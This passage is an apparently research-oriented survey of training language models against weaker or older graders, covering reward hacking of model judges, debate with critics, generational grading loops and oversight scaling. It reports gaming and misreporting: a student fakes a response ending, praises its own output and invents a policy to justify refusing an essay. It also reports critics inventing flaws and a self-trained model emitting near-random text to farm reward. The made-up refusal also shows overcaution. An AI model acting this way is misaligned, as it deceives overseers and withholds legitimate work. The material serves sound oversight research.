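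Zhou also used an even stricter rule as the training reward, in which the grader solved the problem without seeing the student's answer. The rule accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the hacking, but the student's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

This result is hard to apply to weak graders because the grader was, in practice, much stronger than the student. Both were the same model, but the student had to answer without extended reasoning and got only about 20% right, while the grader solved 93%. The main hope for weak graders is that checking an answer is easier than finding one, and the method loses this advantage because the grader effectively writes its own reference answers.

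Suppose the grader can solve only 10 problems out of 100, and the student makes ten attempts at each problem and gets six right. Suppose also that on nine of the problems it can't solve, the grader's wrong answer matches one of the student's ten attempts. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens:

| Problems | Number | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
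| Grader solves them | 10 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| Grader makes a mistake the student shares | 9 | 0 of 54 | 9 of 36 |
| Grader makes some other mistake | 81 | 0 of 486 | 0 of 324 |
| All | 100 | 60 of 600 | 9 of 400 |

The grader rejects 90% of the correct answers. Its FPR is only about 2%, so *J* is still positive, at about 0.08. But the student learns nothing from 81 problems because they produce no reward, and on nine others training favours the shared mistake. GRPO strengthens this effect on those nine by dividing by the group's standard deviation. The single accepted wrong answer in a group of ten gets an advantage of +3.0, while each accepted correct answer on the problems the grader can solve gets about +0.8.

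The 10 useful problems are probably also the easiest. A strong student may already get them right every time, in which case it learns nothing from them either.

The outlook is better if the grader can solve every problem at least some of the time. If it reaches the right answer in 10% of its attempts, the developer can sample many attempts and reward the student according to the share that match the student's answer. A correct answer then gets a reward of about 0.10, and training favours it unless the grader reaches some wrong answer more often, which may well happen on hard problems.

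Zhou found a similar limit with programming problems. Each judge picked one of 16 candidate programs, and Zhou compared how often it accepted its pick with how often that pick passed hidden tests. For an 8B judge, committing to its own solution first reduced the difference from 0.38 to 0.23. For a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the difference grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

### Graders that reason before scoring

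A developer can also have the grader reason before it gives a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general requests with no checkable answer. The researchers treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, with some scoring immediately and others reasoning first. They then used the judges to train students with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

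| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers | Did the students' scores from gpt-oss-120b keep rising? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasons first | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasons first | 89.3 | Yes |
| 8B, reasons first, but never saw gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | No |
| 8B, reasons only briefly | 79.9 | No |

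Students eventually learned to fool every judge that scored immediately. Larger judges took longer to fool, but neither rubrics nor a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it. On fixed answers, the 4B reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14B judge did, yet gpt-oss-120b rated the students trained with the 4B judge much more highly.

The students' responses show that this apparent success came from fooling the grader. When asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, a Llama-3.1-8B student refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then added a marker suggesting that its response had ended, followed by an assessment praising the refusal and an invented policy that forbade this exact request. Liu and colleagues found this strategy in all 100 of the student's responses they inspected. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions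 to target this strategy, but the model still gave the responses high scores.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1. On a creative-writing benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, it preferred the student's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The judge used to train this student was half the student's size, so a student trained against a small judge can learn to fool much larger ones.

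The reasoning judges seem to have led the students to tricks that also worked on gpt-oss-120b, probably because these judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and picked up some of its blind spots. That would explain why the judge that wasn't trained on this reasoning led to ordinary hacking. The experiment shows that a high score from a stronger model is poor evidence that a student hasn't learned to cheat. Reasoning may still help a grader, particularly in mathematics, where it can expose a wrong sum.

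### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues' main remedy is *debate*. The student plays two roles, a generator that solves the problem and a critic that argues against the solution. One round works as follows:

1. The generator writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it and writes a short critique.
3. The weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. Six votes out of eight give them 0.75 and 0.25.

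Training improves the generator and critic roles at the same time, so when the generator finds a new trick, the critic earns reward for exposing it. After training, the developer keeps only the generator's first answer.

Debate raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. Kenton and colleagues say this recovers 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on reference answers. Measured from the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, the performance gap recovered rises from 0.56 to 0.76. The gain in peak accuracy is small, and the comparison with reference answers rests on a single run. The stability is more valuable than the higher peak to a developer who can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

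Two simpler changes to the judge's task failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one sped up hacking, because its preference depended on things other than correctness. When the student had to write its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. A debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, which suggests that the critic has to keep learning alongside the generator.

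The critic can hack the judge as well. Without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every debate, and according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also make it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic used bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. It was told to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for getting them rejected, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

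With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply brought accuracy close to what debate achieved with the normal judge. But a separate experiment shows how much a weak judge can hold back a capable critic. Kenton and colleagues used reference answers to train the critic to classify solutions itself, and it learned to do so reasonably well. It improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

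Some judges also appear to be too weak to benefit from a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a strong debater and a weaker judge without training any of them. In three, adding a critic reduced the judge's FPR by 7 to 10 points compared with letting the model that wrote the answer defend it unopposed. In the other two, including the pairing with the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, it made no measurable difference. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge has to be above a certain level of capability for debate to help.

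Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge gains more from extra rounds, but they weakened a fairly capable model by limiting its output. Their finding may not apply to a model that can't follow the argument.

Earlier work found a benefit from having an opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training models to debate raised their judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, did not improve accuracy.

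### Why training records aren't enough

The researchers in these experiments could recognise judge hacking because they had some measure of quality that they kept out of training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a developer can't reliably detect it from the training record alone. Their argument compares two possible worlds with the same grader, problems, starting model and training algorithm:

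1. In one world, every answer that the grader accepts is correct. In the other, some of the accepted answers are wrong.
2. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, which are the same in both worlds.
3. The student's answers, rewards, gradients and parameters therefore have the same probabilities in both worlds.
4. A monitor that sees only this record must raise the alarm equally often in both. If it catches hacking 90% of the time in one world, it gives a false alarm 90% of the time in the other.

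Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. No correction based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers, because the record would look the same if the correct and incorrect answers were swapped.

The proof assumes that the grader stays fixed and never rejects a correct answer. Model graders do reject correct answers, but allowing for this only adds possible worlds, so it doesn't help the monitor. More importantly, the proof rules out only methods that work whatever the truth is. People usually know something about the task, so they can guess that something is wrong when a solution impersonates the judge. Such guesses are least reliable for tidy wrong answers like the ones Zhou's student wrote.

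The developer needs some independent information about correctness. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

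They then audited some of the accepted answers by looking up whether each was correct. Training made the errors this found less likely, with an adjustment to keep the overall acceptance rate rising as before, so that probability moved from accepted errors to correct answers. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised final accuracy to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%. The task was artificial and had one known loophole, so a real grader with many weaknesses might need more audits.

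Detecting a problem can take far fewer checks than correcting it. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 accepted answers has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. The developer should keep these checks out of the reward, or the student could learn to satisfy them too.

The checks should also differ in kind from the grader. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the students learned to fool gpt-oss-120b even though it never graded them during training. Reference answers, tests and careful human review are safer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a particularly thorough check. A 4B student trained against deliberately weakened verifiers while a hidden exact verifier scored every response, so the researchers could see at each step how far the reward had moved from the truth.

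Few real tasks have an exact verifier. A developer without one could still mix in some problems with known answers and track the grader's false positive rate on those. This would reveal tricks that the student uses everywhere, such as impersonating the judge, but it could miss tricks that work only on tasks without known answers.

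## Repeating the process over several generations

A developer can use each newly trained model to grade the next one during training, with model 1 grading model 2, model 2 grading model 3, and so on. If each model can grade its immediate successor well enough, a series of small steps might produce a model far too strong for model 1 to have graded directly. But a model can also learn a mistake from its grader and pass it on to the model it grades.

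The idea is older than reasoning models. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*, which builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones, without any outside reward. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person answers questions with help from the current model, M. The developer repeatedly trains M to imitate the answers of the person and model together, called Amp(M). Amp(M) also inspects M whenever the imitation target changes.

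A human overseer who can ask M many smaller questions should do better than M alone. An older model grading by itself has no such help, so the chain depends on checking being easier than solving at every step.

### The odds of a correct answer

In a toy version of the loop, the developer samples answers from the current model in each round, keeps the ones that the grader accepts, and trains the next model to imitate them. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer (the number of correct answers for every wrong one) by the grader's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate (TPR/FPR).

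A model that is right 20% of the time has odds of 0.25 of being right. If the grader has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, the odds become 0.25 × 0.8/0.3 = 0.67, so the next model is right 40% of the time. The table continues this calculation for three rounds, first with a grader whose TPR and FPR stay constant and then with one whose FPR rises, as it does when students learn to fool the grader.

| Round | FPR, steady | Correct afterwards | FPR, climbing | Correct afterwards |
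|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 20% | – | 20% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 40% | 0.3 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 64% | 0.6 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 83% | 0.8 | 47% |

In the last round of the second case, the grader accepts wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones, so accuracy does not improve. If the FPR then rose to 0.9, a fourth round would lower accuracy to 44%.

This kind of filtering depends on the ratio of the two rates, whereas GRPO's direction depends on their difference, *J*. Rad and colleagues' strict and lenient graders both had a *J* of 0.3. From a starting accuracy of 20%, one round with the lenient grader (TPR 1.0, FPR 0.7) would raise accuracy only to 26%. The strict grader (TPR 0.3, FPR 0) would leave only correct answers but keep just 6% of the samples.

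The calculation simplifies a lot by assuming that the next model reproduces the accepted answers in exact proportion and that the current model is right 20% of the time on *each* question. If the current model always solved a fifth of the questions and never solved the others, 40% of the accepted answers would be correct, but the next model would still solve only the same fifth, because filtering can't supply an answer that the current model never wrote.

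The most doubtful assumption is that the grader makes fresh mistakes every round. Suppose instead that a tenth of the wrong answers contain a mistake that the grader never detects, and that it accepts 22% of the other wrong answers at random. Its FPR still starts at 0.3, and its TPR stays at 0.8.

| Round | FPR in this round | Correct afterwards | Contain the unnoticed mistake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
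| Start | – | 20% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 53% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 54% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.93 | 50% | 49% |

Here the FPR rises even though the grader hasn't changed and no student has searched for a way to exploit it. Each round removes errors the grader detects, so the errors it misses make up a larger share of what remains. Accuracy eventually falls because the grader still rejects a fifth of the correct answers but accepts every answer with the undetected mistake.

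### Frozen, lagged, refreshed or joint

The developer's choice of grader for each generation affects both drift and shared errors. Drift can mean that the student's answers move away from those the grader grades well, or that the grading standard moves away from what the developer wanted.

If the developer uses the same frozen grader for every generation, its standard can't drift, and scores from different generations remain comparable. But the students' answers still drift, and every generation trains against the same blind spots, as in the second table. A frozen completion policy is less vulnerable to this problem because a program checks the outcomes of its continuations. Setlur and colleagues' fixed policies kept helping after the students had become stronger than them.

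A grader that lags by one generation improves along with the models it grades, but it may also inherit its predecessor's blind spots. Model 2 learned from answers that model 1 accepted, so it may make the mistakes that model 1 overlooked and then approve them in model 3. This is a serious concern because Lu and colleagues found that graders accept more wrong answers from models that solve problems the way they do. If the blind spots were unrelated, each new grader would catch most of the mistakes that its predecessor missed, and accuracy could keep rising as it does with the steady grader. The grading standard can also shift slightly each time the grader is replaced, and a developer who compares only neighbouring generations may not notice the cumulative change.

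Refreshing the grader during training means retraining it on the student's latest answers, as Kirchner and colleagues did between rounds of their prover–verifier game. This can close a loophole soon after the student finds it. But retraining requires new labels, and the grader will learn any errors in them. If the old grader labels the new answers, the retrained grader will learn to repeat its mistakes. The developer also can't treat a rising score as progress without rescoring old answers, because the grading standard has changed.

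Joint training teaches one set of parameters to answer and grade at the same time. The grader never falls behind the student, but the two are likely to misunderstand the same things. The two skills also seem to support each other. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to judge its own answers also made it better at solving problems. The rewards for judging depended on reference answers, so this result is not evidence that a model can safely teach itself to judge without them.

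Joint training also makes a new kind of reward hacking possible when one reward covers both the answer and the model's judgement of it. The model could earn the judgement part by writing an obviously wrong answer and correctly marking it wrong. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses reward hacking in models that handle images and text by computing separate advantages for answering and judging, and applying each only to the tokens for that task. Rewarding the model for ranking better answers above worse ones, instead of for a yes-or-no verdict, also improved its AUC by up to 0.19.

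### What developers have built

DeepSeek-R1 is an example of one round of this process, since its reward model learned from the preferences of the older DeepSeek-V3. Documented systems that repeat the process with an older and weaker grader are much harder to find.

Researchers at Meta describe something close. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, use a finished model to help pretrain a new one, and say that the finished model would typically come from an earlier cycle. For each passage of training text, they:

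1. Take the next 128 tokens of the document as one candidate continuation.
2. Have the finished model write an improved version as another candidate.
3. Sample further candidates from the student.
4. Have the finished model judge them all, and train the student to prefer the best to the worst.

In the experiments, however, the grader was stronger than the student. The student was a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the judges were Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-120B. When the student continued from an existing checkpoint, judges preferred its text to that of an ordinarily pretrained model up to 86.3% of the time, and its factuality score rose by 36.2% in relative terms. These results are good evidence that strong models can teach weak ones, but they don't test repeating the process over several generations.

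The set-up suggests that an old model is safer to use during a new model's pretraining. The new model starts out knowing nothing, so the old model is stronger until the new one overtakes it. The old model's judgements are probably most reliable in that period.

Tan and colleagues also found a way to get training labels for the 8B judge without asking people to compare passages. They had a larger model add faults to passages, so they already knew which version of each pair was better. The judge had initially favoured continuations that felt complete over ones that fitted the context, and this training corrected that. A judge trained this way may still miss faults that the larger model never introduced.

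Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, graded its own answers to open-ended requests by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. Moonshot wrote some of these rubrics to discourage reward hacking. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the grader using K2's latest attempts at tasks that a program could check, so the grader was up to date rather than an older version of K2.

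Moonshot hoped that as the critic got better at judging checkable tasks, it would also get better at judging tasks like creative writing. This may work for habits such as careful reading, but a program that checks sums can't correct a critic that has come to overrate confident prose. Moonshot has since replaced K2 with newer models. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes one trained jointly on text and images, and Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. K2's critic is therefore evidence about the method but doesn't show how Moonshot trains models today.

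*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a working generational loop, a system built to write mathematical proofs. Experts first scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a verifier to predict those scores. But the verifier could earn full reward by correctly giving a flawed proof a low score while citing problems that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second checker to confirm that the reported problems were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the checker's score. The checker's average rating of the verifier's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

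In each round, they trained the verifier, started the proof writer as a copy of it, and then trained the writer on the verifier's scores. The next verifier started from a model that combined both skills. The verifier is therefore one stage of training behind the writer, but it isn't a smaller or clearly weaker model.

The writer also had to assess its own proof. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. A proof that scored zero therefore still received 0.24 if the self-assessment admitted its flaws accurately and argued the point well, but nothing if the self-assessment called the proof perfect. Shao and colleagues added this because the writer, when asked to write and assess a proof in one go, tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, although the two shared parameters.

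As the writer improved, its errors became harder to label. The researchers had the verifier read each new proof many times, and had further checks confirm or dismiss every problem it reported. If enough readings gave the lowest score because of confirmed problems, the proof got that score. If no reported problem was confirmed, it got a 1. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments.

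Extra readings help because many misses are random. If the verifier detects a particular flaw in one reading out of five, 16 independent readings will all miss it only 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶). But extra readings also produce more false objections. If each reading of a sound proof has a 5% risk of one, 16 readings will produce at least one 56% of the time, so the objections need checking too. Spending extra computing time on readings and checks restores some of the benefit of iterated amplification, because it makes the verifier a stronger judge.

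If the verifier can't detect a flaw, the procedure labels the proof correct no matter how many times the verifier checks it, and trains the next verifier to do the same. The final results suggest that this didn't ruin the system. Human experts judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. However, the system used a great deal of computing time to search for and check those proofs, and the training loop started with expert labels.

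DeepSeek later merged the two roles in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), where the model in training also uses rubrics to grade its own attempts at tasks that a program can't check. Reinforcement learning jointly improves its attempts and its grading. DeepSeek dropped its conventional reward models for these tasks and says the new approach needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. It also calls the scoring highly robust, but the model's approval of its own work can't establish that, because the same misunderstanding could affect both the work and the grade.

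For one set of formal mathematics tests, *DeepSeek-V4* combines self-grading with a check that doesn't share those errors. The model writes proofs in ordinary language and keeps the ones that pass its own verification. An agent then uses the remaining proofs to guide its writing of a formal proof, and only a strict proof checker can mark the result correct.

DeepSeek once took preferences from an older model but now has the current model grade itself. Using an older model as the grader therefore has less practical support than its simplicity might suggest, though DeepSeek's change doesn't show that older graders work badly.

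### The inductive argument for safety

Some of the appeal of the loop comes from safety. People may be unable to judge a very strong model, but they could check a weak one thoroughly and have each trusted model check the next. The argument resembles a proof by induction:

1. People can confirm that model 1 grades honestly and competently.
2. An honest, competent grader can tell good behaviour from bad in a successor that is only slightly stronger.
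3. A successor that does well under such a grader will itself grade honestly and competently.
4. The risk of failure at each step is small enough to stay small when added up over all the steps.

If all four hold, every model in the chain is trustworthy.

The claim about model 1 is the easiest to defend, at least if people have used and studied that model for a year. The claim that a grader can tell good reasoning from bad fails whenever the student learns to fool it. In several experiments, a fixed grader lost most of its ability to tell the two apart within one training run.

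A student that solves problems well can still be poor at picking out correct solutions. Training rewards it for its answers, but the next step relies on its verdicts. The developer can test its grading on labelled answers before making it the next grader, but those answers can't come from the model it will grade, which doesn't exist yet. The student could also pass by recognising what its grader rewards, which is no reason to trust it to grade the next model.

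### When every round passes and the result gets worse

The result can get worse even if every decision in the chain is correct by the grader's own measure. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a chain of programs. The test has six tasks and counts a correct answer only if it arrives within a time limit. The starting program solves all six tasks, but too slowly to score. Each update makes the program fast on one more task but unable to solve another.

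| Version | Correct and in time (test score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Every update raises the test score, so a gate that applies the test perfectly accepts all three, even though the program ends up solving half as many tasks. The test doesn't measure this loss, which involves no deception or grading error. A grader that can follow short proofs but not long ones could reward a similar trade, in which each generation loses some difficult proofs and makes easy ones tidier.

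This shows that a guarantee about the test score in each round doesn't guarantee what the developer wants over several rounds. It doesn't show that such a decline is likely, since Moser and colleagues built the chain by hand. They also point out that a test with a longer time limit would have revealed the slow successes and so exposed the loss. This suggests a practical defence of using a quick test each round and one with a longer time limit from time to time. It is an open question how fast a model could drift if it adapted to that schedule.

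A more general theorem in the same work shows that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every program that is a real improvement and reject every program that isn't. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on its own code, then fails if the gate approves it and succeeds if the gate rejects it. Making the gate's decisions random doesn't avoid the problem, and hiding the gate only makes such a program harder to build. The theorem covers the worst case over all programs, so it is weak evidence about ordinary students and graders. It also doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

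### The shortest possible generation

In the most extreme version of this loop, the model becomes its own grader after every update. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For each problem, the model wrote 32 answers, and the most common one served as the reference answer for that update.

With two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new competition problems roughly matched that of a model trained on true answers. With the third and harder set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, so all its attempts agreed with the majority and earned the maximum reward. Training on one of the easier sets for more than two passes also caused a collapse.

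The model collapsed because the reward measures agreement, not correctness. As long as the model's most common answer is usually right, rewarding agreement mostly rewards correct answers, and training can strengthen what the model already partly knows. Rahman and colleagues had found majority voting useful only for Qwen models specialised in mathematics. This was also a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, but it still collapsed when trained for long enough.

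Majority voting is a cruder signal than an older model's verdict, and it shifts as the student trains, whereas an older grader stays fixed. But the experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that many small steps are safe because each is small, since no single update moved the model far. The developer could have used a small set of problems with known answers to tell when to stop, as Shafayat and colleagues recommend.

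### Adding up the risk

The inductive argument also depends on the total risk staying small. If each handover independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that ten all succeed is about 90%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to about 60%.

Smaller steps should make each handover safer, but they also mean more handovers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this trade-off by treating oversight as a game between a weaker guard and a stronger opponent. They use Elo ratings, as in chess. If the opponent's rating in the game exceeds the guard's by *D* points, the guard wins with probability

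1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

so a guard 400 points behind wins one game in 11. In *nested* oversight, each model that the guard has successfully overseen becomes the next guard, and the chain succeeds only if the guard wins every game.

A hypothetical game illustrates the effect of the number of steps. Suppose the final model's general ability is 400 points higher than the first guard's, and the game gives guards a 300-point advantage over equally able opponents.

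| Number of steps | Ability gap per step | Chance of winning each | Chance of winning all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 200 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 133 | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | 100 | 76% | 33% |

Two steps work best, and adding more lowers the chance of success. If the game gave guards no advantage, a single step would be best and would succeed only 9% of the time. The chain is therefore useful only when overseeing is easier than evading oversight, and a grader needs much the same condition.

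Engels and colleagues then estimated the guards' advantage by having language models play four games. For a 400-point gap in general ability and the best number of steps, these were the estimated chances of success:

| Game | The guard's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping a company | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
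| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |

Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better in most of the debate tests, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the opponents more than the guards, mainly because stronger models were more likely to produce a working backdoor, not because they hid it better.

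These percentages don't predict how a training loop would perform. The models played single games against opponents following instructions to deceive, and Engels and colleagues calculated the chains by assuming that the steps are independent. In a training run, a grader makes thousands of judgements, and one wrong verdict needn't be fatal. The same arithmetic still applies to repeating the whole process, where a 1% risk of permanent failure per repetition becomes an even chance after 69 repetitions.

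### A judge outside the loop

A developer can break the chain of dependence by separating two jobs that the loop combines: giving rewards and deciding whether to keep the new model. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on robot arms and self-driving systems. Each generation trained with the loop's own judge. A *sealed* judge then compared the new version with the old one on test conditions fixed in advance and hidden from the training process. The researchers kept the new version only if the sealed judge confirmed an improvement, and otherwise went back to the old one.

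The sealed judge draws test conditions one at a time and runs both versions on each. After each test, it updates a range that should contain the true average difference. It accepts the new version once the whole range is above zero and rejects it once the whole range is below. The calculation accounts for this repeated checking, so the chance of a wrong decision stays below a limit set beforehand. At a limit of 5%, ten generations produce an average of at most 0.5 wrong decisions, however the training process behaves.

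The judges in these loops made serious mistakes. In one generation of the robot experiment, the judge accepted 65 of 196 failed attempts as successes. In the driving experiment, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 16% to 38% in a city that the loop never trained on, similar to the rise in the toy case.

Better judging inside the loop would have solved only part of the problem, because some driving systems actually improved on the loop's own data but got worse in the unseen city. A judge that made no errors on the loop's data would still have kept 8 of 15 such systems. This is the real-world counterpart of Moser and colleagues' time limit, since the loss was again outside what the judge could evaluate.

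Sealed judging also kept improvements that the loop would have discarded. In a driving experiment designed to produce real gains, the sealed judge confirmed all 11 improvements at the first step, while the loop's own critic accepted only one. The driving score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 with the sealed judge and to 0.649 with the critic. On the robot task, however, the final systems improved less on average with the sealed judge (0.18) than with the loop's own (0.21), although the sealed judge's systems did slightly better from new starting positions.

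None of these systems were language models, and the driving and robot simulators supplied a score that the researchers could treat as the truth. A developer training a model on mathematics or programming could similarly hold out a set of problems with known answers, while an older model keeps supplying the rewards.

For essays or research ideas, the sealed judge would have to be people or another model. Sealing a model stops the student from training against it directly, but doesn't remove errors the model shares with the grader. Liu and colleagues' student models fooled gpt-oss-120b without training against it.
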